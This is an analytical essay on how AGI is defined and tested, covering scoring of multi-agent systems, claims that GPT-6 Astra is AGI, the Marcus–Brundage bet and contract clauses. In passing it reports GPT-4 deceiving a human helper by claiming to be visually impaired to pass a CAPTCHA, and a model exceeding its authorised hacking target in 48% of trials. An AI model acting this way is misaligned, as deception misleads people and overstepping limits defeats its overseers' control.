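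Where we draw the boundary of a system affects how we can test it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, present a story in one session and ask about it in another. If the system is the model in one conversation, the questions go to a different system that never read the story. The test makes sense only for a system that persists across conversations, such as a model with a permanent memory.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how many AI actors are involved when an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. In their example, the copies consult another company's model and some cheap open ones, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The scholars would count actors by coherent sets of goals, because punishing an agent deters it only if the punishment affects what it wants.

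They compare the problem to deciding whether identical twins, Anna and Betty, should count as one agent or two. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did is useless, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each is happy as long as either succeeds, the law should treat them as one. They propose a legal entity for AI systems, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could lose its money and computing power by trusting an AI whose goals differ from its own, so they expect successful A-corps to become coherent agents. But human companies face similar pressure and still employ people who act against the company's interests, for example by padding their expenses.

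Shared goals are a sensible criterion for treating several copies as one system when assigning liability, but they are not enough when judging intelligence. Eighteen copies with the same goal that never exchange messages are making eighteen separate attempts at a problem. To count as one problem-solver, they also have to use one another's results.

### The extended mind

An agent that keeps notes in a file resembles Otto, a character whom the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, a character with a normal memory, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga, and that being outside his skull is no reason to exclude it.

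The usual objection is that this argument includes too much. If the notebook counts, then a phone, the internet and a friend who is good with directions might too. Clark and Chalmers tried to limit the argument to things that a person uses constantly, can reach easily and trusts without checking, but many people's phones meet all three conditions. Schneider's global brain includes even more, since anything that supplies it with information can be a node.

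An examiner can count a component as part of the system if it will be there whenever somebody uses the system, though a philosopher of mind needs a more ambitious rule. By the examiner's rule, a notes file that comes with the product is part of the system, but an engineer who restarts the agent when it crashes is not, unless every customer gets that support.

### Harnesses, helpers and people with tools

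GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 are both correct, but they belong to two systems that contain the same model. A human helper can make an even bigger difference. Schneider mentions that GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out, by hiring a person and falsely claiming to be visually impaired. GPT-4 deserves some credit for finding help, but the person solved the puzzle. If the helper may do anything, even a very weak model would pass any test the helper could pass. One safeguard is to test the helper alone and see how much the model adds.

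The people an AI system is compared with also have tools. An accountant with a spreadsheet can do more than one with a pencil, and an accountant with an AI agent may do more still. If the comparison lets people use any available tool, no AI system can stay ahead of them for long, because they can use that system too.

Genewein and colleagues deal with this by specifying which humans a system is compared with. AGI has to match roughly one median person of today on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence has to beat enormous teams of experts with 2010 technology. They set that threshold so high partly to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins, since one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. The human teams are credited with the best result that a well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size,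 so adding people can't lower the threshold.

They also considered calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference. This would avoid choosing a year for the technology, but it might set a much higher bar, because people could use AI to increase their own abilities. They worried that readers would take it to mean people were obsolete, even though an AI system would still need people to decide which results were worth having.

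Fixing the comparators works well at the extremes. If a system beats tens of thousands of experts at nearly everything, it hardly matters whether we call it an individual. At lower levels of capability, the number of copies still matters. Genewein and colleagues think that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems would probably amount to superintelligence, so the same model could be AGI as one copy and superintelligence as a million copies. A team of 50 agents that could replace a small law firm falls in between, and neither comparator fits it.

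### Reporting the whole system

One remedy is to publish every score with the model, the harness, the number of copies, the human help and the cost. Here are some invented results for one model:

| Harness | Copies | Human help | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | none | $0.20 | 35% |
| notes and tools | 1 | none | $2 | 60% |
| notes and tools | 20 | none | $40 | 70% |
| notes and tools | 1 | an expert checks for 15 minutes | $27 | 80% |

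The harness adds 25 points for $1.80. Nineteen more copies add 10 points for $38, while the expert adds 20 points for $25. Someone who saw only the 80% might credit the model with the expert's work, and someone who saw only the 35% would underestimate what customers could do with the model.

Reported costs should be dated because computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. In the invented example, the 20 copies would cost $2.50 per task after two years, while the expert would still cost $25. The copies would have become the cheaper option without any system becoming more intelligent, which is a good reason to report cost separately from the score.

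Some of the information will be hard to get. Arbel and colleagues note that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models, and its developer may not reveal which ones. The report should also cover preparation, because engineers can spend months before the test tuning a harness on similar tasks. A developer could still advertise only its best row, but that would be harder if everyone had to publish a standard row for one copy of the system, with a common harness and no human help. For the people in the comparison, the report should give their number, tools, time and pay.

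The definition of AGI, not the rule, determines which row to use when deciding whether a system qualifies, and it should fix the conditions before anyone sees the results. Gubrud wanted machines that could replace people, so the row with the expert would not satisfy him, because a person is still doing part of the work. A hospital whose doctors will check every diagnosis should look at that row first.

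## Whether present AI systems meet the definitions

AGI still had no agreed definition or test when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

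The AGI Society quotes a plainer remark by Brockman, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) connects Brockman's view to OpenAI's phrase "systems generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI governance researcher Rebecca Johnson asks which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with which tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

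Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in the company in February. Huang therefore had an interest in the answer, which is a reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false. He had also declared AGI in March, and that time he gave a definition. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. R&D World adds that a briefly popular app would be enough, and that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. This is an odd test of generality, since nearly every person would fail it and an AI could pass it with one lucky app.

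Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra can't. He is probably right, but gaps of this kind can close quickly. On a test of turning printed string quartets into digital notation, OpenAI reports a score of 0.84 out of 1 for Astra and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it.

The economist Basil Halperin would look for signs of AGI in the bond market. He argues that if investors expected much faster growth, real interest rates would rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. That small response is good evidence of what investors expect but weak evidence of what Astra can do, because a machine could match people at everything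 and still cost too much to change the economy.

The argument continued as newer models appeared. Live Science's October article *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since come out, and neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### The case that AGI is already here

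The most careful argument for yes came out seven months before Astra. It is by a philosopher, two computer scientists and a fourth scholar who works across data science, philosophy and policy: Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have general intelligence, although no person is perfect, knows every field or can do every mental task.
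2. A machine therefore doesn't need to be perfect or universal to have it. It also doesn't need to think as people do, or to surpass them.
3. What it does need is breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in them.
4. People infer intelligence in one another from conversation and behaviour, and should judge machines on the same kind of evidence.
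5. Current language models show both breadth and depth, so they have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the claim about current models into three tiers. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the lowest as basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that the models of early 2026 had reached the expert tier and that general intelligence doesn't require more.

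The evidence for expert ability is stronger now, because Astra has done mathematics that few people will ever match. It solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

The argument from human limits to machine limits is less secure. A lawyer who knows no medicine could have gone to medical school instead, so the gap in her knowledge mostly reflects what she chose to study. If a machine can't build up a skill over months of practice, more time wouldn't fill its gap. The fact that no individual can do everything therefore excuses missing knowledge better than it excuses an inability to learn. Chen and colleagues reply to complaints about slow learning that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year.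 That is right about chess, but a definition like Chollet's measures the difference in how fast the two players learned.

The definition is also a problem. Chen and colleagues begin with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", a much stricter standard than being strong in several domains. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. One can accept every premise about breadth and depth and still deny that the models can do almost all human tasks. The conclusion then holds for general intelligence in a fairly relaxed sense, but not for AGI as most people trying to build it define it.

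In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the premise about judging by behaviour. He compares it to judging fruit by its looks, which works well in a grocery store but would stop working if you knew that many people were making fake fruit. Engineers have trained language models on human writing, so the models could sound intelligent without being intelligent. Maudlin thinks his objection takes account of where the behaviour came from and isn't bias against machines.

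The best way to answer him is to test models on new problems, since nobody can have trained a model on their answers. One of OpenAI's checks suggests that both sides are partly right. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI then tried flaws from the previous three months, which were less likely to have been in the models' training data. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. But a lookup table would score far below 39% on new problems, and Astra also found two flaws that nobody had known about.

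Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that models make things up, replying that people have false memories too. A commenter on Daily Nous responds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are unreliable, whereas a model's mistakes are hard to predict. OpenAI found Astra three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate what it can do, but a user still can't tell which of its statements to check.

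Some commenters reply to the complaint that models don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks this dismisses the complaint too quickly, because adapting one's goals to new situations may be part of what makes intelligence general. It's hard to test this ability fairly in models, because developers don't want them to show much initiative. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a very difficult or impossible hacking task without the model's usual safeguards, it went beyond its authorised target in 48% of trials, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI presents Astra's restraint as an improvement, and it would make little sense to count it as a lack of intelligence.

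### What Astra has shown, and what other systems have shown

Since neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's launch results. These are some of them, apart from the ARC-AGI scores:

| Test | What it involves | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
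| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | using ordinary software through a screen | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | agents' work on a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | working from a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | professional tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | very hard questions in many subjects | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |

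Combining the best scores from each row would describe a system that doesn't exist, because Astra leads in most rows but Claude Fable 5.1 leads on Humanity's Last Exam. Somebody could write software that sends each task to the stronger model, but that would be a new system and would need its own test, since it could choose the wrong model.

The AGI Society argues that the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI announced within days of the AGI claims, is evidence of what OpenAI can build but not evidence that Astra is AGI. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check.

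The same principle weakens some of the Society's own entries. For Turing's imitation game, the Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. GPT-4.5 did pass, but GPT-4o, without instructions to act human, did slightly worse than ELIZA, so one GPT model's result doesn't necessarily hold for another. The Society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by producing something that its designers can't explain from its design. This test may have become too easy. Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful", and designers who don't understand why their models succeed can't explain most of what the models produce.

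Live Science reports another complaint, that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised instructions. OpenAI did give Astra extra guidance for one coding benchmark, FrontierCode, such as telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup. OpenAI says it did not tune the wording for the test. Any advantage was small, since Claude Fable 5 did about as well. The adapter made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, but it is closer to a change in memory than to extra guidance.

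### Long work, lasting memory and physical skill

Critics of the AGI claims usually point to work that takes many steps. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". Astra, a newer model, is much better at using a computer. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its 72.6% score on that benchmark includes partial credit, so it probably completes a smaller share of the tasks. It fails more than half of the tasks on AutomationBench. Without a GDPval score, it is also harder to check whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

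The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that high benchmark scores are not enough to establish general intelligence. His *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* cites research in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation, and an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Some of that research dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about Astra. His general point still holds, because Epoch's tests on real office work and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index show that AI is still much better at answering hard questions than at finishing a job.

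Memory is harder to judge. On a test of finding the right one of eight similar items in up to a million tokens of text, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can also keep notes when its input fills up and search what came before. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman argues that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in a scratchpad, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. He is surprised by how well simply writing things down has worked.

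His view fits definitions based on performance, but OpenAI's results show only that Astra can find information, which is just part of learning. No result in the launch tables measures whether Astra improves over weeks at the same job.

Physical skill matters only under some definitions. Chen and colleagues point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. This is a good argument against requiring a body that moves, but Hawking had about twenty years of ordinary physical experience before his illness. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, adds that controlling one's movements is one of the things human minds do. OpenAI's launch results for Astra cover screens, code and text, so they can't show whether Astra would pass Wozniak's coffee test.

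### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

One test with conditions fixed in advance did exist before Astra. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected faster progress than Marcus did. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks and agree that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000.

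Ten unrelated systems can't share the work, but developers may adapt a system to each task if this costs no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's time. The two left out physical tasks, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in hardware. A panel of judges will decide, so the evidence below is only a rough guide:

| Task | Level | Nearest evidence for Astra |
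|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists | ordinary adult | none in the launch results |
| Understand a new novel beyond its literal text | ordinary adult | finds details in very long texts, which is easier |
| Write newspaper-quality biographies and obituaries without inventions | ordinary adult | no direct test |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | ordinary adult | human-level efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are simple |
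| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | expert | praise from a legal AI company, but no count of invented cases |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | expert | 53.3% on the main set of FrontierCode |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books | the very best | none in the launch results |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | the very best | none in the launch results |
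| Make Nobel-quality discoveries | the very best | helped with results on prime numbers |
| Convert written proofs into a form a computer can check | the very best | converted the Navier–Stokes proof |

*Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus counts one or two tasks as done. He has money on the outcome, but the number looks reasonable. The game and proof tasks are the most likely to be done, though even their conditions are strict. To pass the proof task, a system has to convert all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction to Astra, that reports suggested "a genuine advance".

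A low score on this list is weak evidence against AGI, because the list is much harder than most definitions. Roytburg presents it as describing what a well-educated adult can do, but very few adults can write an Oscar-quality screenplay. A person who could do every task at the ordinary and expert levels would score six, which is too low for Brundage to win the bet. The four tasks for ordinary adults are more informative. A developer who wanted to show that a system was general could start by publishing its results on new films and novels.

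### The verdict under each definition

In this table, "not shown" means that nobody has produced the evidence the definition requires, so a better test could change the answer even if the systems stayed the same.

| Definition or test | Do the best systems meet it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended breadth (Agüera y Arcas) | yes | language models do many things nobody directly trained them to do |
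| Breadth and depth across domains (Chen and colleagues) | yes | expert-level results in mathematics, science and coding |
| Turing's imitation game | yes, in five-minute conversations | interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time |
| Positive correlations between test scores (Gignac) | yes, as a population | models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others |
| Adaptation with limited knowledge and resources (Wang) | yes, but so does Q-learning | agents change their approach as they learn a task |
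| Median person on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | probably | they outdo most adults at academic questions and written office work, but there is no agreed list of tasks |
| Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | unclear | they rival professionals at documents but fail most freelance projects |
| Self-understanding, and learning to solve unforeseen problems (Goertzel and Pennachin) | partly | Astra learns new games, but lasting lessons depend on notes |
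| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a person learns it (ARC Prize) | not shown | human-level efficiency in simple games, not in skills generally |
| Well-educated adult in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | no, on the last scores available | GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories |
| At least the human median in every faculty (Burnell and colleagues) | not shown | nobody has released a full profile of a current system |
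| Legg–Hutter score | no verdict | nobody can calculate the score or say where people fall on it |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | no | the best agent completed 15.8% of freelance projects in July 2026 |
| Ordinary paid jobs (Nilsson) | no | no model met Epoch's standard for an employee |
| Replacing people in industry and war (Gubrud) | no | agents still need people to check and finish much of their work |
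| Coffee and robot student tests | not shown | Astra's launch results include no robots |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | no | one or two done, by Marcus's count |
| Indistinguishable from a normal person (Schneider's strict AGI) | no | models are far better than people at some things and worse at others |
| A $1 billion company (Huang in March) | not shown | nobody has identified one that an agent built alone |
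| Patchwork AGI (Tomašev and colleagues) | not shown | nobody has measured what a network of agents gains across many domains |

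## Arguments for and against AGI as a goal

Definitions of AGI differ so much on which systems qualify that the term looks like a poor basis for a contract. OpenAI and Microsoft nevertheless used it in their contract for almost seven years.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. OpenAI might have gained from declaring AGI early, and the definition in its charter was very open to dispute.

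In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This makes some sense in a financial contract, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could pay those investors in full. But it does not work as a definition of intelligence, because a narrow system that was extremely good at choosing advertisements might earn $100 billion, and a machine that could do every human job might not if competitors undercut its price.

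Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology before a declaration, its models would be subject to measurable limits on computing power.

Several rights still depended on AGI until Microsoft (2026) announced new terms in April:

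| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | until 2032, even after AGI | until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | no mention in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verified AGI | until 2030, with a cap |
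| Where OpenAI could sell access to its models for other companies' software | mainly Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | any cloud |

The April announcement describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to Siegler, Brockman confirmed at Astra's launch in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. Under the 2025 terms, if OpenAI had formally declared Astra to be AGI, the panel would have reviewed the claim, and its agreement would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. That review was no longer required by the time Brockman spoke of an "AGI era".

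AGI may still affect another contract, Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (February 2026) cited a report that $35 billion of the $50 billion might depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. GeekWire found that the filings name a stock-market listing as a trigger, but that the other milestone was redacted. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which doesn't rule out a deal in which reaching AGI triggers a payment.

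### What the laboratories say they are building

The AI Now Institute says that companies such as OpenAI first used "AGI" as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later made the term central to their marketing. Other laboratories describe their aims differently.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). His co-founder Shane Legg thinks "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many such tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

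Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and tends to describe it by its results. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in early 2024 that the company's long-term aim was general intelligence, but by mid-2025 he was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

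Amodei's forecasts are the easiest to check, and the one about software developers can be checked in January 2027. Zuckerberg's phrase is the hardest to check because it describes who should have the technology but not what it must be able to do. Even people who use the same term can disagree widely about how close AGI is. In January 2026 Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, while Altman had said that AI was already beginning to move past AGI towards superintelligence.

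### AGI in American law

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 became law in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) therefore used a definition from IBM to explain the term.

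*S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), an earlier Senate bill for a similar committee, did define AGI, as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" makes this very loose, since a developer could claim that a model has it before training is finished.

The defence act doesn't define AGI, but this probably does little harm. The committee has to plan for any AI system more advanced than those that exist, so its members can start work without agreeing on which systems would count as AGI. Their report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

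Definitions matter much more when people can be punished under them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Developers would want to know which abilities count and which humans the system would be compared with. The bill's alternative criterion, that a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, is also hard to test, but it describes the danger that worries the sponsors. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

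### The case for the goal

One general system could serve many needs, including needs too small to justify a system of their own. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks worth $1 million each, and a specialised system for any one of them costs $2 million. Nobody would build the specialised systems, but a general system that did all the tasks would be worth $1 billion, so it would pay for itself even if it cost $500 million. A hospital could use such a system to explain a rare disease to a patient who speaks a rare language, a need no company would design a product for.

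This is a good argument for breadth, but it doesn't fully justify pursuing AGI. A system that did 900 of the tasks would be worth $900 million, and the last 100 might cost more to add than they brought in. A developer seeking profit could stop well short of the full human range.

Another argument is that a distant goal can guide research before anyone can define it precisely. Musser reports that Goertzel and other early users of the term thought AI research needed to be ambitious again after the disappointments of the 1990s. Medical researchers likewise set out to cure cancer long before they knew how many different diseases the word covered.

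AGI can guide research only if the people pursuing it are working in roughly the same direction. They often are, even when they disagree about how much each ability matters. For example, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, so no weighting of the domains would put GPT-4 ahead. But AGI stops being a useful guide when different definitions lead to different priorities. A laboratory that could improve either its model's long-term memory or its skill with spreadsheets would choose memory under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but might choose spreadsheets under OpenAI's.

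### An incoherent idea, a vague one and a bad one

Critics of AGI often fail to distinguish three complaints that need different answers: that the concept is incoherent, that it is too vague, and that it is clear enough but a bad goal.

Critics can object that AGI is a vague goal, an incoherent one, or a bad one, and a better definition would help only with the first objection. A vague goal can still be pursued. An architect can design a tall building without knowing exactly where "tall" begins, although a planning law would need a height in metres. An incoherent goal, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, can't be achieved with any amount of money. Building a bomb that can destroy a city is a perfectly clear goal, but that isn't a reason to pursue it, and a clearer definition of AGI wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that building it is a mistake.

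### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, publicly argued that the concept of general intelligence is incoherent, calling it "complete BS". He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is itself highly specialised. In remarks quoted by Fast Company (2025), he said that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives his example of chess, which he said humans "suck" at because their memory is too small to search through enough possible moves.

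Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that both brains and current AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

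Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues replied in February 2026 that, with the time, memory and attention they have, people can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. They considered what people could learn with unlimited time irrelevant.

That is true if one counts every possible problem. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there are $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, possible rules for which sets to accept and which to reject. Someone who learned one rule per second for a century would learn about three billion. But nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists that nobody has reason to learn, so not learning them is not much of a defect.

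Hassabis's appeal to computability has the opposite fault of being too broad. With unlimited memory and time, a home computer from 1985 could also run any existing learning program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The range of things people can learn in an ordinary lifetime is better evidence for his side. The same child could become a plumber, a judge or a chess player, even if a machine would beat her at chess.

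If "general" means covering the range of tasks people can do, the idea is coherent, and a definition of AGI that compares AI with people needs nothing more. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree. They mark four of the seven definitions they list as inconsistent, because the tasks people can do, or get paid for, are only some of all possible tasks. Dropping the word "general" would remove the inconsistency from all four without changing what anyone had to build.

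They expect this reply, and answer that words matter when choosing a whole field's aim. They worry that people who believe humans are general may try only to copy humans, and ignore useful tasks that no human can do. This worry is sensible, but calling the aim too modest assumes that it makes sense. LeCun himself calls people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". He seems to mean that they are wrong about when human-level AI will arrive, which assumes that the idea is coherent.

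### What a vague goal does to research

The fullest criticism of AGI as a goal comes from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They don't claim to have examined every possible definition, and vagueness is only part of their complaint. They name six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
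- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to loose experiments and inflated claims.
- Presuming value-neutrality: a definition looks purely technical but depends on someone's view of what matters.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck decides which goal wins, whatever its merits.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: a few companies and disciplines set goals that affect everyone else.

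There is no consensus about AGI. Altman and Hassabis, for example, disagree about whether it falls before or after January 2026. The Legg–Hutter score is not value-neutral, because someone has to choose how much weight each environment gets.

The point about bad science depends on the difference between exploring and testing. A team that tries a model on 40 tasks will probably find one where it does surprisingly well. That is useful exploration, but the team can easily write it up as if it had set out to test that ability, and almost any ability can count as a step towards AGI. A team that had promised to match radiologists at reading chest X-rays could not do this as easily. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a paper that took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".

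As an example of a goal lottery, they cite the decades when researchers neglected neural networks while the industry bet on expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. Neural networks turned out to be the better approach. They fear that the field could make a similar mistake now that so much of its money and computing power goes to a few large companies pursuing AGI. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a bigger say for other disciplines and the people AI affects.

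The history supports variety in research, which leaves room for AGI as one goal among many, just as it would have left room for neural networks. AGI was itself an unfashionable aim in the 1990s. The argument is therefore stronger against making AGI the goal of the whole field than against pursuing it at all.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider keeping the goal and defining it better. They grant that the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps, but argue that people like AGI as a goal because it promises a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They add that the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. The events of September 2026 support their point about hype, since Brockman and Huang used none of the many published definitions. But giving up the word might not help much, because Zuckerberg and the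 White House have already switched to "superintelligence".

If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI. They rightly point out that researchers have good ways to test whether a technology meets the needs of particular patients or customers. But those methods work because someone has first specified the patients and the needs, so researchers would still be relying on the specific goals for guidance.

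### Testing a system that has no fixed purpose

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres consider the vagueness of AGI a safety problem. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. An engineer can test a lift, for example, by loading it beyond its posted weight limit. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain the argument, such a test needs "standard operating conditions", and a system that is supposed to work in any environment has none.

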